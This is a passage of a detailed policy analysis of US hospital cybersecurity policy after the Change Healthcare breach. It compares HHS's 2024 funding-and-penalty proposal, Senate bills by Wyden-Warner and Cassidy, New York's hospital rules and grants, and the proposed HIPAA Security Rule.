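The $12 million a year for administration would have come to $6,000 for each high-needs hospital in the first two years, and after that to less than $3,000 for each hospital in the country. With that money, CMS could have processed applications and collected attestations, but it could not have sent people to test many networks. From 2031, when the penalties were to reach full size, the score includes no money for administration. CMS might have found some elsewhere, since the budget separately requested $300 million in implementation funding for the agency between 2025 and 2027. Even so, the amounts suggest that HHS planned to rely mostly on hospitals' own statements,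 as CMS had under HITECH.

### The hospitals' objections

The American Hospital Association publicly opposed the penalties within two days. It had helped develop the cybersecurity goals and supported them as voluntary practices, but it objected to enforcement. It made its case in letters and statements to Congress that March and April.

In *AHA Urges More Congressional Action to Help Providers Affected By Change Healthcare* (2024), a letter to the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, American Hospital Association president Richard Pollack objected to requirements that treat hospitals "as if they were at fault for the success of hackers." He added that no organization can be immune from attack and pointed out that CMS itself had suffered one of the 20 largest health data breaches of 2023.

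At a hearing on March 14, Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the committee, called for "fines and accountability for negligent CEOs," according to CyberScoop's *Health care groups resist cybersecurity rules in wake of landmark breach*. Afterwards he said that industry opposition to effective rules was the main reason the sector was so badly prepared.

Pollack's objection is weak, though Wyden's reply to it was mostly about the industry's motives. A better answer is that the proposal would have penalized hospitals for lacking the required practices, whether or not they had been attacked, and a hospital that had them would have kept its full payment even after a break-in. It is reasonable to expect precautions from a potential victim because much of the harm from an attack falls on patients and neighboring hospitals.

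Pollack's letter also said that cutting Medicare payments would leave hospitals with less to spend on fighting cybercrime. Becerra answered that HHS would first help hospitals invest, and at some point would move from supporting them to telling them, "You had your chance."

That is a good reply for a hospital that received enough money in time or never needed any, but it does little for one that used its $400,000 well, could not hire anyone to maintain the new systems, and then faced an annual cut several times that size. The lost money would have stayed in the trust fund instead of going toward fixing the hospital's security. Congress could have answered much of this objection by starting with smaller cuts, or by requiring a hospital to spend the amount at stake on security before taking it away.

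The American Hospital Association objected that the subsidy was too small. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget* (2024), a statement to a House subcommittee in April, called the benefit per hospital "extremely limited." A longer letter to the Senate later that month (American Hospital Association, 2024) called the plan a "de facto unfunded mandate."

A senior administration official, speaking anonymously to CyberScoop, acknowledged that new standards would add to hospitals' costs while some were still recovering from the pandemic, but said the required steps were only the basics. That seems about right for the essential goals. If Microsoft's estimate is even roughly correct, $400,000 would have more than covered the initial work at most rural hospitals. "Unfunded" is a fairer description of what would have come later. An average of $112,000 would not have paid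 for segmenting the network of a large old hospital, and the schedule included no money for yearly costs after 2030, although the penalties had no end date.

Hospitals outside the high-needs group would have received nothing before the first penalties, but paying them would have repeated HITECH's main inefficiency, which was paying for improvements that hospitals would have made anyway.

The AHA argued that the proposal focused on the wrong part of the sector. It said that over 95 percent of the largest health data breaches of 2023, those exposing more than a million records, happened at vendors, insurers and other organizations that were not hospitals. It also said that enforcing the practices at hospitals "would have done nothing" to prevent the attack on Change.

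Wyden largely agreed about the vendors. The American Hospital Association's *Oregon senator discusses fallout from Change Healthcare cyberattack* reports that he told the association's members that some middlemen had grown so large that they could dictate contract terms to hospitals and posed a risk to the whole system. The administration official made a similar point about consolidation. The Record reported that HHS backed a Senate bill that fall, endorsing mandatory requirements for every organization that holds sensitive data.

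The AHA was right about Change, except that hospitals, as its customers, might have put indirect pressure on it. But the AHA's statistic proves less than it seems to, because a small hospital doesn't hold a million records and so can't appear in the count however bad its security is. Counting records is also a poor way to measure the harm from ransomware that shuts a hospital down, the kind of attack that McGlave and colleagues linked to patient deaths.

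The American Hospital Association still relied on such totals a year later. Its *AHA Statement to Senate HELP Committee on Cybersecurity* reported that breaches affected 259 million people in 2024, up from 27 million in 2020. The Change breach alone accounted for 190 million of them, almost three quarters. These figures make a strong case for regulating large vendors, and HHS's proposal was incomplete without such regulation. But they don't show that hospitals can do without multifactor authentication.

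**Hospitals already have legal duties.** The April letter to the Senate also listed the rules that hospitals must already follow, including the HIPAA Security Rule, accreditation standards, and Medicare's conditions of participation. However, the Security Rule requires what is reasonable for each hospital and does not name most of the practices that HHS wanted. If a hospital's existing duties had already led it to adopt those practices, the new penalty would have cost it almost nothing.

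The AHA preferred that the government pursue the attackers, using intelligence and military powers as well as criminal prosecution. Hospitals can't do that themselves, and it might reduce the number of attacks. But it can't replace basic defenses because, as the AHA acknowledged, many of these groups operate from countries that will not hand them over.

CHIME, whose members manage hospital computer systems, raised more practical concerns. In May 2024 its members still did not know which hospitals would qualify for money, whether the penalties would run through an existing program, or whether the requirements would come first through a revision of the HIPAA rule. Becerra had promised support in general terms, but the published plan did not include these details. CHIME's point was strong because the uncertainty gave hospitals a reason to put off spending their own money. HHS could have removed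 much of that uncertainty by publishing a list of eligible hospitals and promising that early adopters would not lose their share.

The AHA's reaction also bears on the political argument for paying first. Toby Gouker, a security executive at a consulting firm, told CyberScoop that health care organizations would put up "an extreme level of resistance" to mandates without financial incentives. HHS offered incentives, and the largest hospital association still opposed the plan. The offer may have been too small. HITECH paid hospitals about $22 billion in total, around 17 times as much, and its penalties were smaller. The AHA may also have hoped to get the money without the penalties, since it knew that Congress would have to approve both.

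### What Congress did with the request

Congress did not enact any of the proposal, and few people in Washington seem to have expected it to in an election year. A former congressional staffer told CyberScoop that March that the industry would probably "ride this out" until the following year.

According to CHIME, Senator Mark Warner introduced a related bill on March 22, 2024, that would have let hospitals and other providers receive advance Medicare payments during a cyberattack only if they met minimum security standards. The bill offered no money to pay for the security improvements.

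A bill that Wyden and Warner introduced in September 2024 included both the $800 million and the $500 million from the budget proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Proposal Would Set Minimum Cybersecurity Standards for Healthcare Firms*. Congress had not passed that bill either by October 1, 2026, when fiscal year 2027 began and the first $400 million was supposed to become available.

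## September 2024 to December 2026: the bills in Congress

In September 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced a bill with the budget proposal's $1.3 billion, a softer version of its payment cuts, and an added mandate for the whole health sector. Congress has not passed it. In October 2026, the Senate instead passed a bill by Senator Bill Cassidy that contains a mandate but no payment cuts and apparently no money.

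### Who would get the money

The U.S. Senate's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) specifies several details that the budget request left open. All critical access hospitals qualify for the first $800 million. So does any other hospital that is in a rural area or Puerto Rico, is run by the Indian Health Service or a tribe, falls into any of several Medicare categories for small or isolated hospitals, or treats an unusually large share of low-income Medicare patients.

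CHIME could not tell whether HHS meant to include poor city hospitals. The Senate Finance Committee's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act Section by Section Summary* includes them, describing the recipients as 2,000 "rural and urban safety net hospitals." But the bill's low-income test is badly drafted. It refers to a disproportionate percentage of low-income patients "of at least 75 percent." Read literally, that could mean that three quarters of a hospital's Medicare patients must have low incomes, and few city hospitals would pass. The sponsors may have meant the quarter of hospitals with the highest shares of low-income patients, which would be about 770 hospitals. If half of those were not already eligible as rural hospitals, the total would rise from the 1,977 rural hospitals CHIME counted to about 2,360, and the average payment would fall from $400,000 to about $340,000.

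Each eligible hospital that asked would receive a "proportional share," but the bill leaves HHS to decide what the share is proportional to. Shares based on bed count would favor larger hospitals, while equal shares would favor the smallest. Hospitals could not budget for the money until HHS decided.

Unlike Medicare under HITECH, HHS would pay hospitals before they had adopted anything, which helps those that lack cash. But HHS would have little control over the money, because the bill does not require hospitals to account for it or to return it if they never adopt the practices. The second round, $500 million for all hospitals in 2029 and 2030, also does not depend on earlier progress. A hospital could lose part of its Medicare payment in 2029 for lacking essential practices and receive money the same year to adopt enhanced ones.

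### The payment cuts

The cuts start small and grow over five years. The table applies them to the hospital that receives $40 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care, again assuming that its payments stay the same:

| Fiscal year | Practices required | Taken off the yearly increase | Cut in base payment | Hospital's loss | Most it could lose under the budget proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
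| 2029 | Essential | 0.25 points | None | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2030 | Essential | 0.5 points | 0.25% | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2031 | Enhanced | 0.75 points | 0.5% | $500,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2032 | Enhanced | 1 point | 0.75% | $700,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2033 and later | Enhanced | 1 point | 1% | $800,000 | $1.6 million |

By the end of 2033 this hospital could lose $2.4 million, a third of the $7.2 million possible under the budget proposal. But the budget's figures were maximums, so HHS may have intended a schedule like the bill's. For critical access hospitals, the cut starts at 0.25 percent of payments and reaches 1 percent in 2032. One that receives $10 million a year from Medicare would lose about $25,000 a year at first and $100,000 a year by 2032.

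Starting with small cuts partly addresses the American Hospital Association's complaint that penalties would take away the money hospitals need to improve. It also makes the threat more believable, since Congress would be under less pressure to postpone a cut of $100,000 than one of $1.2 million. But $100,000 is about 5 percent of what a hospital this size probably spends on security. If adopting the missing practices would cost the hospital $300,000 a year, it would save money in 2029 by accepting the cut instead.

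From 2031, the payment cut would depend only on the enhanced practices, so a hospital with every essential practice but not the enhanced ones would lose as much as a hospital with neither. If its managers decided they couldn't afford the enhanced practices, the cut would give them no reason to keep up the essential ones. A separate, smaller cut for hospitals that lack the essential practices would fix this.

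HHS would choose which enhanced practices hospitals needed, drawing on requirements written mainly for organizations important to the whole health system or to national security. Requirements that suit a national claims clearinghouse could be far too expensive for a 25-bed hospital.

A hospital could request a hardship exception because of a natural disaster, a bankruptcy, limited internet access or an attack that disrupted its Medicare claims. HHS could accept similar reasons, but the list does not include an ordinary shortage of money. The hospital would have to renew the exception every year and could normally keep it for no more than five years. A hospital exempt from 2029 to 2033 would avoid all the smaller cuts but could face the full cut in 2034. Hospitals could not challenge HHS's decisions on exceptions in court.

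### Attestation, audits and prison

To avoid the cut, a hospital would attest that it had used the required practices during the reporting period for electronic records. CMS would therefore run the penalty alongside its existing program, which CHIME had also been unsure about. The bill keeps attestation, which let doctors make unsupported claims under HITECH, but adds several checks.

Every covered entity and business associate would have to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would list the organization's failings and certify that the organization had fixed them or was following a suitable plan to do so. Each organization would also simulate a serious outage every year to test whether it could keep operating and rebuild its systems. The chief executive and the head of information security would sign a statement that the organization complied with the rules, and publish it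 online.

Knowingly submitting a false report would be a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Willfully missing a filing deadline would carry the same maximum penalties, which seems excessive. The penalties would cover the audits, stress tests and signed statements, but not the hospital's separate attestation to CMS. This gap is probably small, since the attestation would concern many of the same practices as the other documents and other laws already punish false claims to Medicare.

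The threat of prison would discourage lying, but it would not prevent honest mistakes by executives who wrongly believe their staff have carried out a policy, as may have happened at Change. Audits would catch those mistakes more reliably if auditors tested systems themselves, but the bill does not specify whether they must do so or may rely on documents. It also does not require CMS to compare a hospital's attestation with its audit, a step that would take little work and would identify hospitals that attested to practices their auditors had found missing.

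HHS would itself audit at least 20 organizations a year, and it would have to consider an organization's importance to the health system when choosing which to audit. Twenty audits a year could cover the biggest clearinghouses and software vendors, though reaching every hospital would take more than two centuries. The bill defines an organization as systemically important if its failure would have a debilitating effect on access to care or the stability of the health system. Change would almost certainly have qualified, and would then have had to meet the enhanced requirements and send its audits to HHS every year. By covering vendors, the bill answers the hospital association's objection that the budget plan ignored them.

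The burden on small organizations could be heavy. A dentist with one office would need a yearly independent audit unless HHS waived the requirement because the burden significantly outweighed the benefits. HHS would probably have to grant thousands of waivers. The bill would also charge every organization a fee to fund enforcement, and the fees would total up to $40 million in fiscal year 2026 and $50 million in 2027. Each organization's fee would be small. If national health spending is around $5 trillion, a hospital with $500 million in revenue would pay $4,000 or $5,000 a year.

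### Which would come first

The bill sets the subsidies and payment cuts for particular fiscal years, but counts most of its other deadlines from the day it becomes law. The order of events therefore depends on when Congress passes it:

| Event | Deadline in the 2024 text | If enacted in December 2024 | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits begin | 180 days after enactment | June 2025 | June 2027 |
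| HHS issues rules for the minimum standards | 18 months | June 2026 | June 2028 |
| First subsidies become available | Fiscal year 2027 | October 2026 | On enactment |
| Minimum standards take effect | 2 years | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Stress tests and signed statements begin | 3 years | December 2027 | December 2029 |
| First payment cuts | Fiscal year 2029 | October 2028 | October 2028 |

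Even if Congress had passed the bill quickly, hospitals would have had to pay for audits 16 months before the first subsidy. Until the minimum standards took effect, auditors would have measured each organization against HHS's voluntary goals. This would have made the goals partly compulsory, because each organization would have had to fix any shortfalls the auditors found or show that it had a plan to fix them.

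The mandatory minimum standards would then have taken effect about two months after the first subsidies became available. HHS could fine an organization that violated them, with a minimum fine of $500 if the organization did so unknowingly and $250,000 if it willfully neglected the problem and left it uncorrected. The bill would also remove the existing upper limits on fines.

So the two years between the first subsidies and the first payment cuts were not really a grace period. A poor hospital that received its share in 2028 and spent it promptly could already have been violating the mandate for more than a year. HHS would consider the hospital's size and good faith when setting a fine, but the bill has no hardship exception from the standards themselves. To put subsidies before penalties, the bill would have had to delay fines for subsidized hospitals until they had received their money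 and had time to use it.

HHS might also have finished the list of essential practices late. The list would have consisted of the minimum standards plus anything else HHS chose through rulemaking beginning in fiscal year 2027, the year of the first subsidies. Because HHS has to publish a draft rule and consider comments before finalizing it, some hospitals could have received money before they knew everything they were supposed to buy with it. With CMS's usual two-year lag, the first cuts would also have depended on what hospitals did in 2027, while HHS was still finishing the list.

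Democratic senators reintroduced the bill in September 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*). According to National Law Review, its provisions are substantially identical to the original's and the $800 million would run over two years, though the years are not given. If the sponsors kept the 2024 dates, the last column of the table applies, and the first payment cuts would come two months before the minimum standards on which they depend. Delaying the subsidies and cuts by two years would restore the original order. Setting every deadline relative to the date of enactment would be better, because further delay would not change the order.

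### Refusing emergency loans

Warner's own bill of March 2024 would instead have denied emergency Medicare advances to providers that did not meet minimum security standards.

This would have cost the government almost nothing, but it would have been a weak incentive. In the period that McGlave and colleagues studied, only about 0.7 percent of hospitals a year suffered a ransomware attack. If an advance would save a hospital $1 million in emergency borrowing costs, the expected cost of losing it is about $7,000 a year. The possibility of an attack on a large vendor adds to that expected cost, but managers are unlikely to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid it.

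The threat would also be hard to carry out. If the rule had been in force in February 2024, HHS would have had to refuse help to hospitals that could not pay their staff because Change had left a portal unprotected. A hospital with poor security is likely to be short of cash, so it would need the advance more than most. Congress or HHS would probably have waived the rule within days, and hospitals could have expected a waiver.

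Warner seems to have dropped the idea, at least in the bill he introduced with Wyden six months later. That bill confirms that HHS can make advance payments after a cyberattack but attaches no security condition to them.

### The bill the Senate passed

The Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act has been more successful. After senators reintroduced it in December 2025, a committee approved it 22 to 1, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Senate HELP Committee Advances Healthcare Cybersecurity Bill*. The full Senate then passed it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. National Law Review gives the date of passage as October 1, 2026.

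Cassidy had filed a complete replacement text in June, which appears in the Congressional Record for June 9, 2026. Summaries of the passed bill match its main provisions. It would require HHS to rewrite the HIPAA Security Rule so that covered entities, business associates and other private organizations in the health sector must use:

- multifactor authentication
- encryption of patient information
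- monitoring that includes penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in
- other minimum standards drawn from national frameworks, including HHS's goals

This is close to the explicit mandate that would have suited Change Healthcare. But the June text does not specify how often organizations must test or who must do it, and it omits the yearly independent audits in Wyden and Warner's bill. Enforcement would stay with the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which was already understaffed.

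The new rules would take effect three years after enactment, so if the bill had become law in December 2026, a hospital would have had until December 2029 to comply. HHS could also be lenient with organizations in "extraordinary circumstances," but a hospital that has lost money for years might struggle to show that its circumstances are extraordinary.

The bill also offers some relief from penalties. Since 2021, when HHS sets fines or conducts audits, it has had to consider whether an organization followed recognized security practices for at least the previous 12 months. The bill would give HHS a year to write rules on which practices count, what proof an organization must submit and how much following the practices will reduce a penalty. HHS would then have to report every case in which it considered these practices. Wyden and Warner's bill would instead repeal the 2021 provision.

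Clear rules would improve on the present arrangement, since managers have little reason to spend money for an unspecified discount on a possible fine. The discount would be the bill's main reward for adopting the practices early, during the roughly two years between the relief rules and the mandate. The reward would be small, because a discount is worth no more than the fine an organization expects, and the Office for Civil Rights investigates few of the organizations it oversees. The discount also would not help a hospital that lacks the cash to adopt the practices.

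The bill does include grants, which HHS could award for up to three years to nonprofit hospitals, rural clinics, community health centers and Indian Health Service facilities. Recipients could use the money to hire staff, update their systems or pay outside experts, and would have to explain how they would continue the work after the grant ended. Covering salaries and requiring such a plan are both sensible, because staff time is a large part of the cost of security. The mandate would apply to for-profit and county-owned hospitals too, but for-profit hospitals would not qualify for grants, and it is unclear whether county-owned hospitals would count as nonprofit.

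The grants, however, are unfunded. A committee version from February, the U.S. Senate's *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2026* (2026), authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2026 through 2030, which would only have permitted Congress to provide money in a later spending bill. The June text omits even that authorization. Unless the Senate restored it before the vote, the passed bill creates a grant program without authorizing any funds for it. The hypothetical poor hospital from earlier would then be in the same position as under a penalty alone, willing to adopt the practices but unable to pay for them.

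The House had apparently not voted on the bill by December 2026. Greig (2026) asked House leaders of both parties about it in October for *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare*, but none responded. In November, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* still described it only as approved by the Senate. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

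### Why the bill without money got further

The simplest explanation is who sponsored each bill. Wyden and Warner are both Democrats, and by 2026 Republicans controlled the Senate. Cassidy, the other bill's lead sponsor, is a Republican who chaired the committee that approved it. Warner cosponsored that bill, along with Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republican John Cornyn, according to *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Healthcare Cybersecurity* (Townsend, 2026). But party control can't be the whole explanation, because in September 2024 Democrats held the Senate and Wyden chaired the Finance Committee, yet his bill did not pass, though it came only weeks before an election, which left little time.

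Money probably mattered too. Wyden and Warner's bill commits $1.3 billion from the fund that pays for Medicare inpatient care, plus $115 million for CMS to run the program. Cassidy's bill commits no money, so senators worried about spending had less reason to object. They apparently did not mind grants in principle, since the grant program stayed in the bill. The funding line disappeared between February and June, perhaps because someone objected to an open-ended promise.

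The American Hospital Association had called the budget plan a de facto unfunded mandate, even though it came with $1.3 billion. It then supported Cassidy's bill, which is a mandate and has no funding in its June text. Greig reports that the association praised the bill for its grants and asked only for more clarity on whether the rules would cover outside vendors.

It probably objected to the Medicare cuts much more than to the security requirements, though it may instead have expected Congress to fund the grants later. A payment cut is automatic, while the Office for Civil Rights has to prove each violation. Cassidy's bill also gives hospitals three years to prepare and a discount on fines, and it has no felony penalties or user fees. Cassidy's bill is the cheaper of the two for a hospital that expects little enforcement, even without a subsidy.

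Softer enforcement won over the association when an offer of money had not, which adds to the doubt about whether paying first makes strict rules easier to pass. This isn't a full test of the theory, because nobody had received any of the money, so it could not yet have created supporters. Still, a senator trying to pass a security mandate in 2026 would reasonably have concluded that dropping the payment cuts helped more than adding a subsidy.

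The balance could change in 2027 because Democrats won both chambers in the November election (Goldberg, *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*). Cassidy will no longer chair his committee, and Wyden may lead the Finance Committee again, which would give him more power to advance the funded bill. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and the hospital association could point to another bill it prefers.

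## 2023 to 2026: New York's grants and rules, and the separate federal tracks

While Congress considered these bills, New York combined grants with rules. In November 2023, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed binding cybersecurity rules for the state's hospitals and offered $500 million in grants to help them comply, according to National Law Review. The rules took full effect in October 2025, but the state announced the grant recipients only about ten weeks later.

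The federal government handled funding and rules separately. HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule with no funding, and Congress created a $50 billion rural health fund that states may spend on cybersecurity but don't have to.

### What New York required

The state health department adopted the rules on October 2, 2024, using its existing power to set minimum standards for hospitals, so it needed no new law. Hospitals immediately had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and they had a year to meet the other requirements. Ropes & Gray's *New York State Adopts Cybersecurity Program and Incident Reporting Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) lists the main ones:

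- multifactor authentication for anyone who connects to the hospital's internal network from outside
- separate administrator accounts, limited in number and in what they can do
- prompt closing of accounts when people leave, and a yearly review of everyone's access
- controls against fraudulent email
- a yearly risk assessment, a yearly penetration test and checks for known flaws
- a written plan for responding to incidents
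- a chief information security officer who reports to the hospital's board each year

With the provisions on staff training and vendors, the rules touch on at least eight of HHS's ten essential goals.

New York's rules are also more specific than the current HIPAA rule. A hospital can skip multifactor authentication only if its security chief approves the exception in writing, so someone has to take responsibility for it. Written approval would not help with a forgotten portal, as the one at Change may have been, but a penetration test might find it. However, a hospital may use its own staff for the test, and they have less reason than outsiders to look for embarrassing problems.

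In a letter that February, the Healthcare Association of New York State (HANYS, 2024), which represents the state's nonprofit and public hospitals, agreed with "the premise and principle" of the rules but objected to several details. The first draft had given hospitals only two hours to report an incident. HANYS pointed out that this would distract staff during an attack, and the department changed the deadline to 72 hours. The department also lengthened the compliance period and let hospitals use an outside contractor as security chief, which matters to small hospitals that can't recruit one.

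The department did not narrow the scope of the rules, which protect confidential business information as well as patient records. HANYS thought this scope would be too expensive for many hospitals. In its second letter, HANYS (2024) also complained that hospitals often cannot dictate terms to their most important vendors, and argued that "authorities must adopt standards for these vendors" instead. This is a fair point, and the Change breach supports it, but the department's authority in this rulemaking was over hospitals.

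HANYS responded much more favorably to New York's plan than the American Hospital Association did to the federal one. The money may have helped, since HANYS thanked the state for it. But New York's plan also contained no automatic payment cut, and the department could adopt the rules without HANYS's support, so HANYS had more to gain from negotiating the details than from opposing the whole plan.

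### The cost for each hospital

The department estimated that a hospital starting with a weak program would need between $250,000 and $10 million to set up an effective one. Its notice, reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *NYSDOH Issues Revised Proposed Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), also estimates the yearly cost of running the program:

| Hospital size | Number of hospitals | Yearly cost per hospital | Yearly cost for the group |
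|---|---|---|---|
| Small (fewer than 10 acute or intensive care beds) | 15 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $0.8 million to $3 million |
| Medium (10 to 100 beds) | 62 | $200,000 to $500,000 | $12 million to $31 million |
| Large (more than 100 beds) | 114 | $2 million | $228 million |

The last column multiplies the department's figures. All 191 hospitals together would spend roughly $240 million to $260 million a year.

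These rough estimates come from early conversations with hospitals and seem to cover a hospital's whole security program. Many hospitals already had much of such a program in place, so the rules would have added less than the full amount. Still, the estimates are close to the spending that HHS's national study implied for hospitals of similar size.

They also suggest that the $400,000 per hospital in the 2024 federal proposal was modest. It could have paid the lowest start-up cost and left $150,000, enough to run the program at a medium-sized hospital for about four to nine months.

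### The duty came before the money

The state set aside the money before it proposed the rules. Its budgets for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 included $150 million and $500 million for health technology projects, according to Sachs Policy Group, so the total available was $650 million. But an appropriation doesn't help a hospital pay a vendor. The two tracks ran as follows:

| Date | Money | Rules |
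|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governor promotes the $500 million | Governor releases the draft rules |
| January 2024 | State invites applications for up to $650 million | |
| March 2024 | Applications close | |
| October 2024 | Planned start of grant contracts | State adopts the rules, and incident reporting begins |
| October 2025 | | All other requirements take effect |
| December 2025 | State announces 22 awards, worth about $309 million | |

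In January 2024, the department invited applications for the $650 million, though its May 2024 notice said it had "released" the money in January. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York hospitals to receive $300M for IT, security upgrades* dates the awards to December 12, more than 20 months after applications closed and 71 days after the compliance deadline.

A hospital with no spare cash therefore faced the duty before the award. Even the award would not have given it cash upfront, because the state pays these grants as reimbursements. According to the New York State Department of Health's answers to applicants' questions, *Statewide Health Care Facility Transformation Program IV and V* (2024), a hospital can claim only for costs incurred on or after its contract's start date. When one applicant asked whether it could take out a loan to cover the upfront cost, the department said yes, but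 that it would not pay the interest.

The invented hospital described earlier had $600,000 in cash and needed $900,000 for its security practices. A $400,000 grant paid in advance would have been enough, but if the same amount came as a reimbursement, the hospital would have been $300,000 short when the bill arrived, unless a bank lent against the grant.

The rule about start dates could also have penalized prompt hospitals. Unless the state backdated the contracts, a hospital that bought its systems in time for the October 2025 deadline could not recover the cost, while one that missed the deadline could still use its grant to catch up. The state could have avoided this by reimbursing compliance purchases made after the governor announced the rules.

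### What the grants could pay for

The grants also excluded many of the costs that most worried hospitals. The state would pay for equipment, consultants and one-time software licenses of at least three years, but not for salaries, staff training, recurring software fees or any expense incurred after a new system went into operation.

This was partly because of how the state raised the money. It classed $400 million of the $650 million as capital funding, and the department rejected several kinds of expense because they were not "bondable," meaning the state could not pay for them with borrowed money. Governments have good reason to borrow for things that last, such as buildings, but hospitals increasingly rent their security software by subscription and need people to monitor it. HANYS argued in February 2024 that new security systems "do not bring value without ongoing staff and vendor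 support."

The 2024 federal proposal had a similar gap, but its grants could at least have paid a salary for two years.

In other respects New York designed its grants well. The statute behind the $500 million (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2825-H*) makes payment depend on milestones set by the health commissioner. Wyden and Warner's bill, by contrast, would not require hospitals to account for the money. The department also considered whether applicants could borrow elsewhere, which should have steered money toward hospitals that could not have paid for the work themselves.

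This control created paperwork for applicants. Each application needed a work plan with at least 10 objectives, 20 tasks and 30 performance measures. Large hospital systems have staff whose job is to write such plans, but a ten-bed hospital probably doesn't, and it may have decided not to apply.

### Who got the money

About a third of the money went to cybersecurity. Censinet's *New York Allocates $300M for Hospital Cybersecurity and IT Improvements* gives this breakdown:

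| Purpose | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic health records | 10 | $195.1 million |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | $101.7 million |
| Telehealth | 4 | $5.3 million |

The amounts add up to about $7 million less than the $309 million total, so the categories are not exact. Some projects also had more than one purpose. For example, One Brooklyn Health System planned to spend nearly $26 million on both records and security, according to Fierce Healthcare's *N.Y. doles out $300M to fund health IT, hospital cybersecurity projects*.

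Electronic records got the most money because hospitals wanted them. The state had not reserved any of the money for cybersecurity, and each applicant could submit only one project. HANYS had warned that many hospitals were already planning to use the $500 million for basic tools such as electronic records. Rome Memorial Hospital received $19 million to replace six separate record systems with one, which may well improve its security as a side benefit, since one system is easier to protect than six. If the purpose was to help hospitals meet the new rules, the state should have set aside a share for cybersecurity.

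The cybersecurity money was also concentrated. Montefiore Health System in the Bronx received $41.5 million, about two fifths of it. Rochester General Hospital got $15 million. Its parent, Rochester Regional Health, said in *RRH Receives $15 Million State Grant to Strengthen Cybersecurity, Protect Patient Care* (2025) that the grant would support hardware and technology across the whole system. Adirondack Medical Center got nearly $5 million. Most of the state's 191 hospitals got no cybersecurity grant from this round, even allowing for recipients that run several hospitals, but all 191 had to follow the rules.

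For most hospitals, New York's policy was therefore in effect an unfunded mandate. The eight cybersecurity awards total less than half of what the department estimates hospitals statewide must spend on security each year.

It's unclear what happened to the rest of the $650 million. It's also unclear how much of the $309 million hospitals have received, because an award is only a promise to reimburse. The statute requires the department to send legislators quarterly reports with the payment date and progress of each project under the newer of the two funds. Those reports would resolve the question for most of the money.

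### Enforcement in New York

The rules set no penalties of their own. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the department can still impose civil penalties under its general powers, and that it could also act against a hospital's license because the rules are part of the minimum standards for hospitals.

Taking away a license would be a huge penalty, but hospitals have little reason to fear it, because closing the only emergency department in a rural county over a missing penetration test would do more harm than the weak security would. In the adoption condition, P is enormous and q is close to zero. Moderate fines would be more believable, especially if the health department published the amounts in advance.

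The department does not appear to have announced any enforcement under the new requirements. That isn't surprising in the first year or so, and it may be reasonable to be lenient with hospitals that were still waiting for grants. But hospitals will learn from how the department treats the first ones that fail to meet the requirements.

### The proposed HIPAA Security Rule

HHS took the opposite approach to its own HIPAA rule and proposed strict requirements without offering any money. It released the proposal in the last weeks of the Biden administration and published it formally on January 6, 2025. The proposed rule would end most of the flexibility in the existing one by removing the distinction between required and "addressable" safeguards. With limited exceptions, every covered entity and business associate would have to:

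- use multifactor authentication and encrypt patient information, whether stored or being sent
- divide its network into separate parts
- keep an inventory of its technology and a map of how patient information moves through it
- scan for known flaws every six months and run a penetration test every year
- be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours
- audit its own compliance every year
- obtain yearly written confirmation that its business associates have the required technical safeguards

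Unlike New York's rules or the 2024 hospital plan, this would have covered Change directly. It would also have required network segmentation, one of the enhanced goals.

The final rule would have taken effect 60 days after HHS published it, and organizations would have had another 180 days to comply, or about eight months in total. They could have had longer to update existing contracts with business associates. Eight months is enough to set up multifactor authentication at most organizations, but probably not to rebuild the network of a large old hospital. New York's rules were less demanding, and the state still lengthened its compliance period after hospitals explained how hard it was to develop a security program.

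HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or about $33 billion in total. (The $6 billion that a White House adviser gave for the later years was therefore a yearly figure.) HHS argued that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 percent. That is a modest target if the rule works, but the argument includes no evidence that it would. The savings also wouldn't help an organization that has to pay now, because most of them would go to other people or arrive years later.

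Hospitals and their allies objected mainly to the cost and the schedule. In February 2025, a coalition that included CHIME asked the new administration to withdraw the proposal, and also argued that it conflicted with a 2021 law that requires HHS to give organizations credit for security practices they already follow. The cost objection is strong for poor hospitals but weak for UnitedHealth, and HHS could have accounted for that difference by giving small providers more time.

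The American Hospital Association opposes the 72-hour standard, which is a harder case because no hospital can guarantee how quickly it will recover from an attack, especially if the damage is at a vendor. A requirement to practice restoring each critical system, and to fix whatever caused delays, would be easier to meet and would provide most of the benefit.

The proposed rule was still pending in late November 2026, almost two years after HHS published it. HHS finalized changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule that month, but that is a separate regulation about how organizations may use and share patient information. Until HHS finalizes or withdraws the security proposal, hospitals must decide whether to spend money on requirements that may change or never take effect. The sensible course is to start with multifactor authentication, which every version of the federal plans has included, and many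 managers will put off the more expensive work.

### The rural health fund

Congress provided money for rural hospitals in 2025, though not specifically for security. The budget law that President Trump signed that July created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states a total of $10 billion a year for fiscal years 2026 through 2030. CMS divides half of the money equally among states with approved plans and distributes the other half according to rural need and the quality of each state's plan. In December 2025, CMS approved all 50 states' plans, and first-year awards averaged about $200 million.

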